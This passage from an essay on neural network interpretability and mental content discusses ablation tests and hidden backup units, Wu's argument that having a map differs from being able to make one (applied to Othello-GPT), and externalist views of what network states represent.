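The size of a signal is a poor guide to its role, because a later layer can compensate for a weak signal by giving it a larger weight. On Shea's account, the network represents both features because both help to explain how it does its tasks, even if the hard one contributes little to the overall activity. Lampinen and colleagues ask whether brains have similar biases. If they do, neuroscientists who start with the largest signals may be overlooking contents that the animal relies on just as much.

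### Removing a component

Researchers can also test what a network uses by removing a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero. Like silencing part of an animal's brain, this blocks the component but may not block the strategy. If the network still answers correctly, it may be running the same strategy through other components. The 85 sub-networks that Méloux and colleagues found make this plausible. Someone who found only one might wrongly conclude that its parts were indispensable.

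A network can even have a backup that does nothing until it is needed. Suppose we add a unit to the staged network that computes *a* + *b* minus the first unit, replaces any negative result with zero, and adds what remains to the output. Normally this backup is at 0. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4, the effects of different changes would be:

| Change | First unit | Backup | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 9 |
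| Remove the first unit | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Remove the backup | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Swap in a higher value | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Swap in a lower value | 3 | 2 | 9 |

Removing either unit alone has no effect, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Swapping in a higher value does change the output as the algorithm predicts, but a lower value, which should reduce the output to 7, has no effect because the backup cancels it.

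The monkeys compensated gradually for a silenced LIP, but this network compensates within a single run, without learning, so researchers have no early period to examine. They can instead remove components in combination, but even twenty components have 190 pairs and over a million possible combinations.

In both conditions, the backup could represent how far the first unit falls short of *a* + *b*. When the first unit is silent, that shortfall is the whole sum, so the backup could take over without changing its content.

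Removal can also mislead in the other direction. Setting a unit to zero may put the network into a state that no input would produce, and that state could itself cause a wrong answer. Swapping reduces this risk because each activation comes from a real input, although the combination of activations may still be new. The closest equivalent to a strategy-blocking experiment leaves the network intact and changes the inputs so that two strategies give different answers.

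### Having a map and being able to make one

If a state passes all these tests, researchers may conclude that the network has a map of something and uses it. Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that having and using one map doesn't establish that the network could acquire another.

Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can work out the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before. Each then receives reports of which of the 15 possible connections exist between six places in a new environment. One system records them in a new map, but the other can't make a new map and keeps its old one. No question about the original map would have revealed this difference.

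Wu applies the argument to Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found information about the board in its activations. When they altered that information, the network changed its predictions of which moves were legal, even for boards that could never arise in normal play. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the work as evidence that language models build models of the world. Wu agrees that the network represents the board and uses that to predict moves. But it doesn't follow that the trained network could infer another game's rules from examples.

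A system that correctly applies any rule stated to it might still be unable to learn a rule from examples, because that requires working out which rule fits a set of labelled cases.

The argument allows researchers to credit a system with finding routes they have never tested, if they know that it has an accurate map and a sound search procedure. A successful probe supports much less, because the system might not use the decoded information to find routes. Wu also allows that other evidence could make it likely that a system can learn new maps, but having and using one map doesn't guarantee that it can.

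Wu assumes that the two systems' original maps have the same content, and most theories of content would imply the same. But on the strictest version of the whole-role account, the contents would differ, because new reports can replace one map but not the other. This seems to be another reason to think that some differences in role don't affect content.

### What the computation leaves out

The swap test established that the first unit of the staged network plays the role of *a* + *b*, but not what *a* and *b* stand for. Every swap would have the same result whether the inputs were the prices of three items or the weights of three parcels.

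In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend externalism, the view that the content of an AI system's states depends on facts outside the system. In their example, a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections and lets her watch the calculation, but this doesn't answer her question. The bank gets closer to an answer when it explains that the network learned in training to match the scores human assessors had given millions of past applicants.

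If the externalist view is right, even a complete inspection of a network's computation can't settle what its states represent. Lucie's case doesn't prove this by itself. Cappelen and Dever note that the same initial network could have been trained on different data to judge political affiliation, but its weights would then have been different too. Someone who thinks content depends only on the inside of a network could attribute the different content to the different weights. A stronger case needs two networks with identical weights but different contents, like the one that prices pens and pencils and the one that awards points for wins and draws.

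*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) offers evidence for the opposing view. Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled their ten output units, and tried to identify each unit's digit from the connections alone. The method compared the units' incoming weights, on the idea that the unit for 4, for example, might resemble the unit for 9 more than the unit for 0. It identified every unit in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and 38% of units in networks trained without it, where guessing would give 10%. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well.

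The pattern of connections can carry a lot of information about what the output units stand for. But to interpret the pattern, Lässig compared it with the average pattern from five networks whose units already had known labels. An externalist can accept the result, because the pattern, like a fingerprint, identifies something only when there is a labelled record to match it to. The comparison doesn't explain why the units in those networks stood for digits in the first place.
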